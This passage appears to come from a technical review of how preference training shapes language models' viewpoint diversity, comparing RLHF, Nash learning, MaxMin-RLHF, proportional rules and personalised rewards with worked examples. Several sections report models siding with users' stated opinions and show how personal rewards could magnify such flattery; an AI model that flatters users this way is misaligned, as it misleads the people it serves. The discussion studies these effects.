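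Later results are more mixed. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared four checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open model. Later training stages brought its answers closer to the World Values Survey but further from two other sets of surveys, including OpinionQA, so whether training helped depended on which population the model was meant to represent. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that some models produce more varied output than the human data they should match, an error that developers would miss if they tested only for too little variety.

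*Spectrum Tuning* gives broader evidence of how well models adapt to a particular person or group. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as predicting someone's next survey answer from earlier ones. The instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. But on ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, it was more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2.

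Accuracy understates the change. On World Values Survey questions, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but the average probability it gave to the respondent's actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2% (geometric averages, calculated from the published losses). The tuned model still ranked the options about as well as before but put almost all of its probability on its first choice. The same average fell much less for Llama, from about 21% to 17%. Calibration also worsened in all ten comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. These results concern the probabilities that models assign to answers, so they don't show whether the models wrote "I'm not sure" less often.

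These comparisons cover everything that happened between text prediction and the finished model, not only preference training.

### Variety that moves into a single answer

Lake and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against a general loss of viewpoints. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 short questions about controversial topics, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth, and on 50 open-ended questions from online forums. They attribute most of the apparent loss to quality control and to merging several answers into one.

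By the usual measures, the chat model had lost variety. On the controversial questions, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers from the same model rose from 0.17 to 0.36. But the average answer also grew from 37 words to 412, and GPT-4 rated the answers more helpful, at 4.78 out of 5, up from 2.21.

Lake and colleagues then looked for useful content that had disappeared. For each answer from the chat model, they sampled five answers from the base model and had GPT-4 judge how much of their content the chat answer covered. Base answers with a lot of content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, such as a fragment of computer code. When a base answer was helpful, the chat answer covered most of its content.

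They also sorted answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while many more of the chat model's answers presented both. The chat model's answers to the same question were also more alike. For someone who reads only one answer, the gain in balance matters more than the lost variety between answers.

Given the study's results, developers shouldn't treat a fall in the variety between answers as evidence of lost viewpoints unless someone has also checked what each answer contains. The study is weaker evidence that no minority view disappeared. If the base model expressed a view in 4% of its answers, five samples would include it only 18% of the time. Lake and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes rare answers rarer. The categories "yes", "no" and "both" exclude third positions, such as a basic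 income in a debate about the minimum wage. GPT-4 had also gone through preference training, so it might have rated unusual views as less helpful for the same reason that the chat model dropped them.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only small models and only questions in English. They found no systematic suppression of particular viewpoints but warn against assuming that models will handle diverse views well in high-stakes settings.

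Finished models still leave out many viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions in their own words, rated how well eight models' answers represented their perspective, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a group's viewpoint as covered if its members rated the model's answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

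The eight models covered 39% of viewpoints on average. Even together they covered only 69%, counting a viewpoint as covered if any model represented it. The models did better than an answer that represented a single viewpoint, which would have covered about 17%. But when the researchers weighted viewpoints by their support, only DeepSeek V3 beat a hypothetical model that always represented only the largest group.

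These results are compatible with those of Lake and colleagues, because a chat model's answer may cover more views than any one answer from its base model and still omit most views. The study did not include earlier checkpoints, so it can't show whether training removed the missing views. Each question also had only about 60 participants, so a viewpoint with 5% support depended on the ratings of about three people. Supporters can also give a low rating to an answer that mentions their view only briefly or with a strong objection.

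A cheaper version of the test uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings. Its ranking of the models correlated at 0.88 with the ranking from human ratings. That is good enough for choosing between checkpoints during development, but a team should still get ratings from supporters of each view before release.

### Political even-handedness

Developers often say they want their models to be politically neutral. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Meta said at the release of Llama 4 that it wanted a model that could "articulate both sides of a contentious issue" and didn't favour some views over others. A simple test of neutrality is to make matching requests, such as an essay for lower taxes on the wealthy and an essay against them, and compare the refusals, length, quality of argument and number of caveats. Running the same test on the reference model would show whether preference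 training changed the balance.

A model can pass this test and still omit minority views. It might write two equally good essays about taxes without mentioning a basic income. It could also refuse both requests, which would be even-handed but useless. The test checks steerable pluralism for two chosen positions, so it complements a coverage test but can't replace one.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared models' coverage with how politically slanted Americans had judged the models' answers to be in an earlier study. On the 15 questions in both studies, models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a framework for evaluating models, treats this as proof that covering many viewpoints is different from giving safe, centrist answers. The distinction is sound, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. With only seven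 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the true correlation could be positive.

### Gone, or no longer volunteered

A view that is missing from a thousand ordinary answers may still appear when a user asks for it. A developer can check for this by testing for the view in three ways.

| Ordinary question about inequality | Request to argue for tax cuts | "Which of these two answers favours tax cuts?" | Likely explanation |
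|---|---|---|---|
| View is absent | Argues well | Correct | The model no longer volunteers the view |
| View is absent | Fails or refuses | Correct | The model recognises the view but doesn't follow the request |
| View is absent | Fails | Wrong | The model has lost much of its ability to use the view |

The reference model should take all three tests too, because training can't have removed an ability that the model never had.

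Dierking and colleagues used tests like these in a controlled experiment. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas, each with two reasonable answers that reflected opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Every version learned to favour one side. The researchers kept two topics, work and family, out of training to see whether the effects would spread to them.

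With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. They also became steadily worse at answering from the other side when the prompt explained that side's principle and told them to follow it. Both effects spread to work and family questions and appeared with RLHF and DPO. With those two methods, a weaker KL penalty made the models harder to steer.

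When a model failed to follow a request for the other side, it usually also failed to recognise which answer matched that side. Only a small share of the failures involved a view that the model could recognise but refused to use. Training the models on recognition questions alone restored much of their ability to follow requests but left most of the default preference in place.

This shows that one-sided training can damage more than a model's default answer. But the recognition test had the same two-choice format as the training questions, so a model that had learned to pick one kind of option automatically might fail it even if it still understood both sides. Some models that no longer chose the other side's option could still argue for that side in their own words, although further training weakened this ability too. The training data was also far more one-sided than ordinary preference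 data, since the preferred side won every comparison in most runs.

PERSPECTRA also tests recognition. Nie and colleagues took 762 arguments about 100 controversial topics from the debate site Kialo and had GPT-4o rewrite each in five ways as a Reddit-style comment. Models then had to count the opinions in a passage, match rewritten arguments to the originals, and judge which side a mixed passage supported. They tended to count too many opinions and to misread sentences that concede a point before disagreeing with it. An AI judge that makes these errors could credit an answer with viewpoints it doesn't contain, or mistake a nuanced argument for its opposite.

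*Coordinates of Capability* also describes the Political Overton Window, a method from 2025 that maps which political views a model will express and which it will refuse. The width of that range is separate from the model's average position. Two models might both recommend the minimum wage by default, but only one might agree to argue for tax cuts.

### Recovering variety with a prompt

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that changing the prompt can bring back much of the missing variety. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of one joke. A model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one, but when asked for a distribution it tends to give a typical distribution, which contains several different jokes.

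The new prompt was tested on poems at each training stage of Tulu 3 70B, an open model with published checkpoints. The base model's poems scored 45.4% on a measure of how much they differed in meaning. With an ordinary prompt, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With the new prompt, it stayed at about 30%, two thirds of the base model's level. Much of the variety was therefore still available after training, but ordinary prompts didn't bring it out.

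*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a similar gap. When a prompt required every option to appear equally often, more than 94% of calls still produced the same one. In some cases, the odds favored the preferred option by over a million to one, a log-odds lead of more than 14. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 would halve the log-odds lead, but the odds would still be about 1,100 to one.

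Neither result shows that minority opinions survive in the same way. Unlike an opinion, a poem has no supporters who can judge whether the model represents their view faithfully. The earlier finding from Community Alignment is better evidence on values. In that study, asking for diverse values brought traditional answers into far more of the answer sets. A prompt that names the missing view also supplies part of the answer, so a developer should begin with an open question, such as "What else do people propose?", and record how strong a hint the model needs to produce the view.

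A view still counts as lost under the Overton standard if the model expresses it only on request. Someone who has never heard of a basic income won't ask for the case in favour of it.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace the loss of variety to the raters. They argue that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to read, and that this taste affects the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+u(x,y)$$

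where $u(x,y)$ is the real quality of the answer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for typical text, which the reference model gives a high probability. (Their version also has a noise term.) With this reward, the target policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto e^{u(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, training should leave the odds between them unchanged. A preference for typical text instead raises those odds to a power greater than 1. Suppose a reference model matches the survey on inequality, all four policies are equally good answers, and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$. The power is then 2, so the share of answers naming the minimum wage rises from 55% to 81%, and the share naming tax cuts falls from 10% to 2.7%.

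The researchers tested this idea on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality.

This supports a preference for familiar text, but two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity or relevance, and clear answers may also be more typical. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so the estimates can't be used directly in the exponent. Familiar wording can also express an unpopular opinion. For example, an argument for lower taxes can consist entirely of phrases that people have heard many times, whether or not most of them agree with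 it.

### Finding the cause

The results for Tulu 3 show that comparing only the first and last checkpoints can mislead. With ordinary prompts, the variety of poems fell by 34.6 points in total, but supervised fine-tuning accounted for 24.6 of those points, about 70%, before DPO began. Someone who compared only the base model with the DPO model would wrongly attribute the whole loss to preference training.

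Other behaviours also change before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how often models sided with a user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. Base models in three families already did so about 72% of the time. In one family, the rate reached 96% after mid-training, a stage that follows the main text-prediction training.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that supervised fine-tuning can also exaggerate a majority. They used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained three base models on mixtures in which one group's answers made up between 0% and 100% of the examples. On the questions covered by training, every method exaggerated the imbalance in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning and training sequences that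 ended in DPO did so more than sequences that ended in GRPO. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the effect.

The order of training also affected how easily a later stage could undo a preference. Further supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mixture restored equal agreement with both groups, whatever the model's starting preference. DPO on the same mixture left the model close to its starting preference. A developer may therefore find the same skew before and after preference training, in which case that stage neither caused nor corrected it.

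Comparing a model's checkpoints from just before and just after preference training separates the effects of that training from earlier changes. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) made this comparison for DPO, using pairs in which people had written both answers. Human-written answers became less probable after DPO in every combination of model and dataset. Exposure to text from other models wasn't the reason, because the pairs contained none. The effect on what the models wrote depended on whether they had first learned to imitate the human answers. DPO moved their writing away from those answers in all four cases with that step, and closer to them in three of the four cases without it.

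Even this comparison can't show that the reward for a particular feature caused its loss, because other possible causes act in the same stage of training. Hedges might become rarer because the reward model penalises them, because it gives shorter answers higher scores, or because the trained model has become more accurate and needs fewer of them. Random variation in sampling can also remove rare answers.

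To separate them, a developer can train several copies of the same fine-tuned checkpoint with the same prompts, algorithm, $\beta$ and number of steps, and change only the reward for hedges. If hedges start at 40% of answers, the penalty is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the target formula predicts these results:

| Reward during training | Predicted share of hedged answers |
|---|---|
| Original reward, with a penalty of 0.1 | 8.3% |
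| Same reward, with 0.1 added to every hedged answer | 40% |
| Same reward, with the penalty doubled to 0.2 | 1.2% |
| Random reward, unrelated to the answer | 40% |

If adding 0.1 keeps the hedges, the penalty caused the loss; otherwise, something else did. A large drop in hedges with the random reward would suggest that the algorithm or chance was responsible. Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, because a single run could lose hedges by chance. The developer should also check the program that detects hedges, because if it misses "the evidence is mixed", that phrase would still be penalized.

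Dierking and colleagues' experiment used nearly this design to study values. They trained copies of the same models towards each side of every value, and the models' defaults moved towards the side they were trained towards, even when the original model leaned the other way. The training signal therefore determined the direction of the loss. For expressed uncertainty, the equivalent test is to retrain with a changed reward, which is covered in the section on changing the training objective.

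## Choosing how to combine preferences, or not combining them

If retraining with a changed reward shows that the reward caused a loss of minority views, nuance or expressed uncertainty, the developer can combine the same votes by a method other than Bradley-Terry fitting. Some methods let answers compete head to head, others protect the worst-off group, and others give each group its share of the answers. Some systems keep a separate reward for each user.

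### One electorate under four rules

Suppose 51% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. Answer A might recommend a higher minimum wage, B job training, and C lower taxes on the wealthy. Assume that raters always choose the answer they prefer and compare every pair equally often. Each rule then determines how often the model gives each answer.

| Rule | A | B | C |
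|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (RLHF without a KL penalty) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nash learning without a KL penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Proportional rule | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| Highest score for the worse-off group | 33% | 67% | 0% |

Suppose 51% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 49% rank them B, C, A. Borda count gives an answer 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and none for a third, so B averages 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 2 = 1.49 points, A averages 1.02 and C averages 0.49. Fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, so RLHF without a KL penalty would always answer B, although a majority prefers A to each of the others.

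RLHF therefore favours the majority's choice when there are two answers, but it can favour a compromise when there are more. B wins here because nobody ranks it last, and it would keep winning until the first group made up two thirds of the raters. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. They also report the classic objection that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

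A developer may want a compromise, but whether RLHF protects balanced answers depends on where raters rank them. Suppose a fourth answer, D, covers all three policies, and everyone ranks it just below their own favourite. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, D averages 2.00 and B 1.98, so unpenalised RLHF would choose D. But in the earlier example with satisfaction scores, the balanced answer came last because minimum-wage supporters preferred even the job-training answer to it.

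The result also depends on which answers raters see. None of the four rules ever gives C, but without C among the options, A would beat B by 51 to 49. Near-duplicate answers can change the result too. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so five paraphrases share roughly the weight of one answer. But the developer has to choose how to measure closeness. A measure based on wording might treat "raise taxes on the wealthy" and "lower taxes on the wealthy" as near-duplicates and reduce the weight of both views.

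### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback does without a single reward for each answer. The developer trains a preference model that reads two answers and predicts the share of raters who would choose the first. The policy then competes against versions of itself, and training makes the winning answers more probable. The target is the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

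$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a rater prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. If one answer beats every rival by a majority, as A does, the unpenalised target is to give that answer every time.

Nash learning is most useful when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A single score for each answer cannot represent this pattern. Nash learning trains the model to give each answer a third of the time.

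Developers normally add a KL penalty here as well. The target then satisfies

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi^*)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $P(y\succ\pi^*)$ is the chance that answer $y$ beats an answer from the trained policy. This chance lies between 0 and 1, while a gap between Bradley-Terry rewards has no upper limit, so the same $\beta$ leaves more variety. In the earlier 80/20 example with $\beta=0.1$, the minority's answer keeps a share of 4.7% under Nash learning, compared with about one in a million under RLHF.

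The penalty also changes the result for A, B and C. If the reference model produces them equally often, Nash learning at $\beta=0.1$ produces A 46.5% of the time, B 50.0% and C 3.5%. At $\beta=0.01$, it produces A 73% of the time and B 27%. RLHF at $\beta=0.1$ produces B 99.9% of the time. These comparisons make Nash learning look somewhat better than it is, because its payoffs and RLHF's rewards use different units. The difference would be smaller if a developer set each $\beta$ so that both policies moved equally far from the reference model.

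Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that Nash learning, like RLHF, is sensitive to near ties when the penalty is very weak. With 1,000 votes on A against B, chance alone would put B ahead about a quarter of the time, and the whole policy would switch to B. They also note that Nash learning isn't monotonic, so an answer can lose probability when some raters move it up their rankings.

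### Protecting the worst-off group

The last rule in the table maximises the average rank score of whichever group does worse. If the model gives A, B and C with shares $a$, $b$ and $c$, the first group's score is $2a+b$ and the second group's is $2b+c$. Both equal 4/3 when A gets one third and B two thirds, and no other mix gives the worse-off group more. This result doesn't depend on the groups' sizes, so if the split were 99 to 1 instead of 51 to 49, the 1% would still get its first choice in two thirds of the answers.

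*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models when the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group.

1. Start with one reward model per group. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of its own raters, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing.
3. At each step of reinforcement learning, find the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy, then update the policy towards that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

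They motivate the method with what they call an impossibility result. It gives a lower bound on how much a group loses when it gets a model trained on one pooled reward instead of a model trained for that group alone:

$$\text{loss}_u\;\ge\; C\,\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-w_u)}{\beta^2}$$

Here $w_u$ is group $u$'s share of the raters, $\varepsilon$ measures how much its preferences differ from everyone else's, and $C$ combines the other constants. The bound is higher for small groups, groups with unusual preferences, and weak KL penalties. It is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size, because the proof outline squares the difference in rewards but the final bound doesn't.

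The theorem doesn't show that another rule would do better. When groups want different things, any single model, including one trained with MaxMin-RLHF, must serve at least one group less well than a model tailored to that group would.

The experiments on reward models are more persuasive. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences, then varied each group's share of the data used to train a single reward model. The last column below shows the model's average accuracy across the two groups, weighted by group size.

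| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Overall accuracy with the same mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At a ratio of 10 to 1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than random guessing would. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss this, because overall accuracy is slightly higher than in the balanced case.

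Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, on three pairs of groups. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. For the second group in each pair, MaxMin-RLHF won 60.0%, 56.0% and 55.6% of comparisons, while ordinary RLHF on data mixed 10 to 1 won between 45% and 46%. But the MaxMin models appear to have been trained on evenly split data. Ordinary RLHF on evenly split data won 52.0%, 54.0% and 52.6%, so MaxMin-RLHF's average advantage over it was only about four points. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points.

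In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is encouraging for differences in style, but those two preferences are easy to reconcile. A model that has to recommend either higher or lower taxes can't satisfy both sides in the same way.

MaxMin-RLHF also compares rewards between groups, but votes alone don't justify this comparison. Adding ten points to all of one group's rewards wouldn't change the choices they predict, but it would make that group look well served, so training would ignore it. A developer can reduce this problem by measuring each group's gain over the reference model, though the groups' reward scales may still differ. Supporters of A could also gain by exaggerating. If they pretended to find B as bad as C, the rule in the table would raise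 A's share from one third to one half.

### When the worst-off group is small

When each group has a separate reward model, that model learns only from its own group's votes. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that, with MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups' scores came close only when the minority was at least about 20%.

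Their alternative uses everyone's comparisons to learn a set of features that all groups share, such as brevity or correctness, and then learns how much weight each group gives to each feature. In their theory, the limit on a separate reward model's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons the group made, while the shared version's limit depends in the same way on the total from all groups. For a group that made 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the shared version's error limit would be one-tenth as large as the separate model's, other things being equal.

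The researchers tested both methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the mathematics test, the majority mostly wanted brief solutions, while the minority mostly preferred solutions that use guiding questions. The table gives the average score of the model's answers by the minority's standard. A model trained on the true preferences scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

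| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, separate reward models did better than shared features once the minority made up 15% of the data, perhaps because they then had enough examples to learn the group's distinct preferences. MaxMin's mathematics score was lower with a 5% minority than with 1%, despite the extra data, so results may vary a lot between training runs.

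The test suited the shared method because the researchers gave both groups a common preference, for brevity in reviews and for correctness in mathematics. A minority that disagrees with the majority about everything would gain less from the majority's votes. The researchers also assume that the developer knows which group each rater belongs to.

### Giving each view its share

A proportional rule gives each answer as often as raters rank it first. Kim and colleagues turn this aim into a condition called population-proportional alignment:

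$$\frac{\pi(y_k)}{w_k}\ge\alpha$$

where $w_k$ is the share of raters whose first choice is $y_k$, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on the rankings. At $\alpha=1$, every answer gets exactly its share. A second condition limits manipulation. However a group misreports its rankings, its favourite can get at most $\gamma_1 w_k+\gamma_2$ of the probability, where $\gamma_1$ is positive and the two constants add up to 1. A group can therefore take over the whole policy only if it already includes everyone.

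Kim and colleagues add two older requirements, monotonicity and Pareto efficiency. Pareto efficiency means that if everyone prefers one answer to another, that answer should be favoured. Borda count meets both older requirements but neither of the new conditions. Nash learning meets only Pareto efficiency, and lottery voting, described earlier, meets all four.

Pairwise votes don't always reveal people's first choices. Suppose half of the raters rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, and nobody ranks B first. Now suppose half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B. Every pair still splits 50/50, but B is now the first choice of half the raters. An algorithm given only the totals for each pair can't distinguish these populations, however many votes are collected.

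The votes do limit each answer's share of first choices. Everyone who ranks an answer first prefers it in every pair, so that share can't exceed the answer's worst result against any rival. In the original example, A's worst result is 51%, B's is 49% and C's is 0%. These limits add up to 100%, so each answer's share must equal its limit. In the 50/50 case, each answer's limit is 50%, so many combinations of shares are possible.

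Kim and colleagues' method works out which population shares could have produced the votes, then builds a policy close to those shares that satisfies all four conditions. An adjustable setting moves the policy from proportional shares towards the answer that beats every other, if such an answer exists. They tested the method on recommendation tasks and on language models.

Instead of inferring raters' first choices, developers can often show raters all the answers and ask which is best. This requires more reading per vote.

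Proportional rules reproduce raters' mistakes along with their opinions. If careless clicks give a nonsensical answer 10% of the votes against a sensible one, a proportional policy choosing between the two gives the nonsensical answer 10% of the time. Proportional rules also count only first choices, so an answer like D, which everyone ranks second, would never appear.

### The dispute over average satisfaction

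Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether RLHF even satisfies users on average, a more modest question than whether it is fair to minorities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends average satisfaction as the target, arguing that widely accepted axioms justify adding up users' utilities.

Gölz and colleagues give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. A user prefers answer $x$ to answer $y$ with probability

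$$\sigma\big(\kappa\,[u(x)-u(y)]\big)$$

where $u$ is the user's utility and $\kappa$ measures how reliably choices follow utility. (The original paper calls this number $\beta$, which here stands for the KL penalty.) At $\kappa=5$, a user picks the better answer 73% of the time when the difference is 0.2, and 99.3% of the time when it is 1. An alignment method's distortion is

$$\frac{\text{average utility of the best available policy}}{\text{average utility of the policy that the method produces}}$$

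in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the satisfaction they might have had.

For example, suppose 31% of users get a utility of 1 from an answer about tax cuts and 0 from its rival, while the other 69% get 0 from the tax-cut answer and 0.2 from the rival. The tax-cut answer has an average utility of 0.31 and the rival 0.138. Yet at $\kappa=5$ the tax-cut answer wins only 49.3% of the votes, because votes reflect little of the difference between strong and mild preferences. Without a penalty, RLHF and Nash learning would both choose the rival, and average utility would be less than half of what was possible.

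Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable when each user makes one comparison. Their worst-case bounds for large $\kappa$ are as follows.

| Method | No limit on movement from the reference model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about $\kappa/2$ | at least about $\kappa/2$ |
| Nash learning | about $\kappa/2$ | about $\kappa/2$ |
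| RLHF and DPO | at least about $\kappa$, at most of order $\kappa^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ |

Nash learning therefore has the best possible guarantee, which holds for every reference model and every method of sampling pairs that the researchers considered. RLHF's exponential loss looks much worse.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and those that the reference model gives. They studied RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme rewards. In a representative range of KL penalties, its distortion is roughly proportional to $\kappa B$, where $B$ is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. With no mismatch, the distortion is proportional to $\kappa$,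 as it is for the best possible method.

The example with A, B and C helps explain why a mismatch matters. B gets its high reward by beating C. If the reference model never gives C, those wins are weak evidence of whether users would be happier with A or B, but they still determine which one training favours.

The reply, which shares an author, Haghtalab, with the original paper, narrows the original result but doesn't overturn it. Developers who sample comparisons from their own reference model and clip the rewards needn't expect an exponential loss. Those who use public comparisons between other models' answers have more reason to worry. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

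This is in tension with the earlier advice to request rare views by name, since doing so also makes the candidates differ from the reference model's usual answers. The drawback is probably small, because raising a view from 4% of candidates to 15% multiplies its share by 3.75, and the natural logarithm of that is only 1.3.

A method with a better worst case can still do worse in a particular case. If the rank scores in the first example measured real satisfaction, RLHF's choice, B, would average 1.49, while Nash learning's choice, A, would average 1.02. Low distortion doesn't protect minorities either. An answer that gives 90% of users the maximum utility of 1 and the other 10% nothing has an average utility of 0.9, so its distortion can't exceed 1.11.

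Collecting more information from raters would help every method that aims at average satisfaction. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under suitable assumptions, asking people to pick the best of three answers can reveal much more about their utilities than asking them to choose between two. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Keeping rewards separate

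All the rules so far produce one policy for everyone. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a pooled reward serves an average user who may not exist. In one of her examples, 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats, and a model trained on their averaged preferences becomes direct with everyone. If the reference model gave both kinds of answer equally often, RLHF at $\beta=0.1$ would make 98.3% of answers direct. Personal rewards would let each user get the kind they prefer. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised models.

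Training a full reward model for each user would take far more data than most users provide. Variational preference learning instead summarises each user with a short list of numbers, $z$. One network reads a few of the user's past choices, $D_u$, and estimates a range of plausible values $q(z\mid D_u)$. A shared reward model then scores answers with $z$ as an extra input. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\Big[\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D_u}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z)-r(x,y^-,z)\big)\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

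where $y^+$ is the answer the user chose, $y^-$ the one they rejected, and $p(z)$ the range of values expected before seeing any choices. The first term rewards correct predictions. The second keeps the estimate close to a typical user until the choices give a reason to move it. In effect, the method tries to recover the hidden context that an ordinary reward model averages over.

A developer can also build a small set of reward models without sorting raters into groups. Halpern and colleagues describe fitting the set so that, for each pair of answers, the share of models that score one answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. The system can then show one answer from each reward model, use the model that fits a user's stated preference, or pick a model at random for each conversation. Showing several answers side by side comes closest to the Overton standard.

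In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) uses personal reward models as a jury. The method learns a few basic reward functions from many people's comparisons and describes each person by the weight they give to each function. According to work Freedman cites, ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's weights. When a user asks a question, the language model writes several different answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the answer to use. To keep up with changing values, the developer later asks new people a small set of the original questions and estimates only their weights.

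Freedman tested the idea with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, who gave different weights to six moral concerns such as care, equality and authority. Both who was on the jury and which voting rule was used could change the outcome substantially. Her main rule was instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place votes. This keeps near-duplicate answers from splitting their supporters' votes.

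A jury makes the method of combining preferences visible, but it still has to pick a winner. If 51 jurors rank three answers A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A, then A wins under instant runoff and simple plurality, but B wins under Borda count. If everyone ranked a balanced answer, D, second, instant runoff would eliminate it immediately because nobody ranked it first. A jury that decides every question this way could overrule the same minority every time.

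Freedman suggests that a varied jury may resist attempts to exploit flaws in any one reward model, but this helps less when all the models share a flaw. The jurors' reward models use the same underlying language model and the same basic functions, so a penalty on hedges in either could affect every juror. The test pairs described earlier should therefore be used to check the basic functions as well as the final vote. Fixed basic functions also can't represent a concern that played no part in the original comparisons.

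### Objections to personal rewards

Personal rewards could increase flattery. Suppose that 70% of the time, a user chooses the answer that agrees with them. The fitted reward gap is 0.85, and at $\beta=0.1$ the trained model would favour agreement by about 4,800 to one if both kinds of answer started out equally likely. Personalisation stops a majority from overriding this user, but a small $\beta$ still magnifies the user's own majority preference, so the model would almost never give the disagreeing answers they prefer 30% of the time.

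Personalisation could also isolate users from other views. Halpern and colleagues warn that it may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Checks on answers across the whole population could miss this, as in the earlier example of a thousand sycophantic conversations. Gârbacea lists filter bubbles among the risks and thinks developers can manage them by personalising within fixed safety limits.

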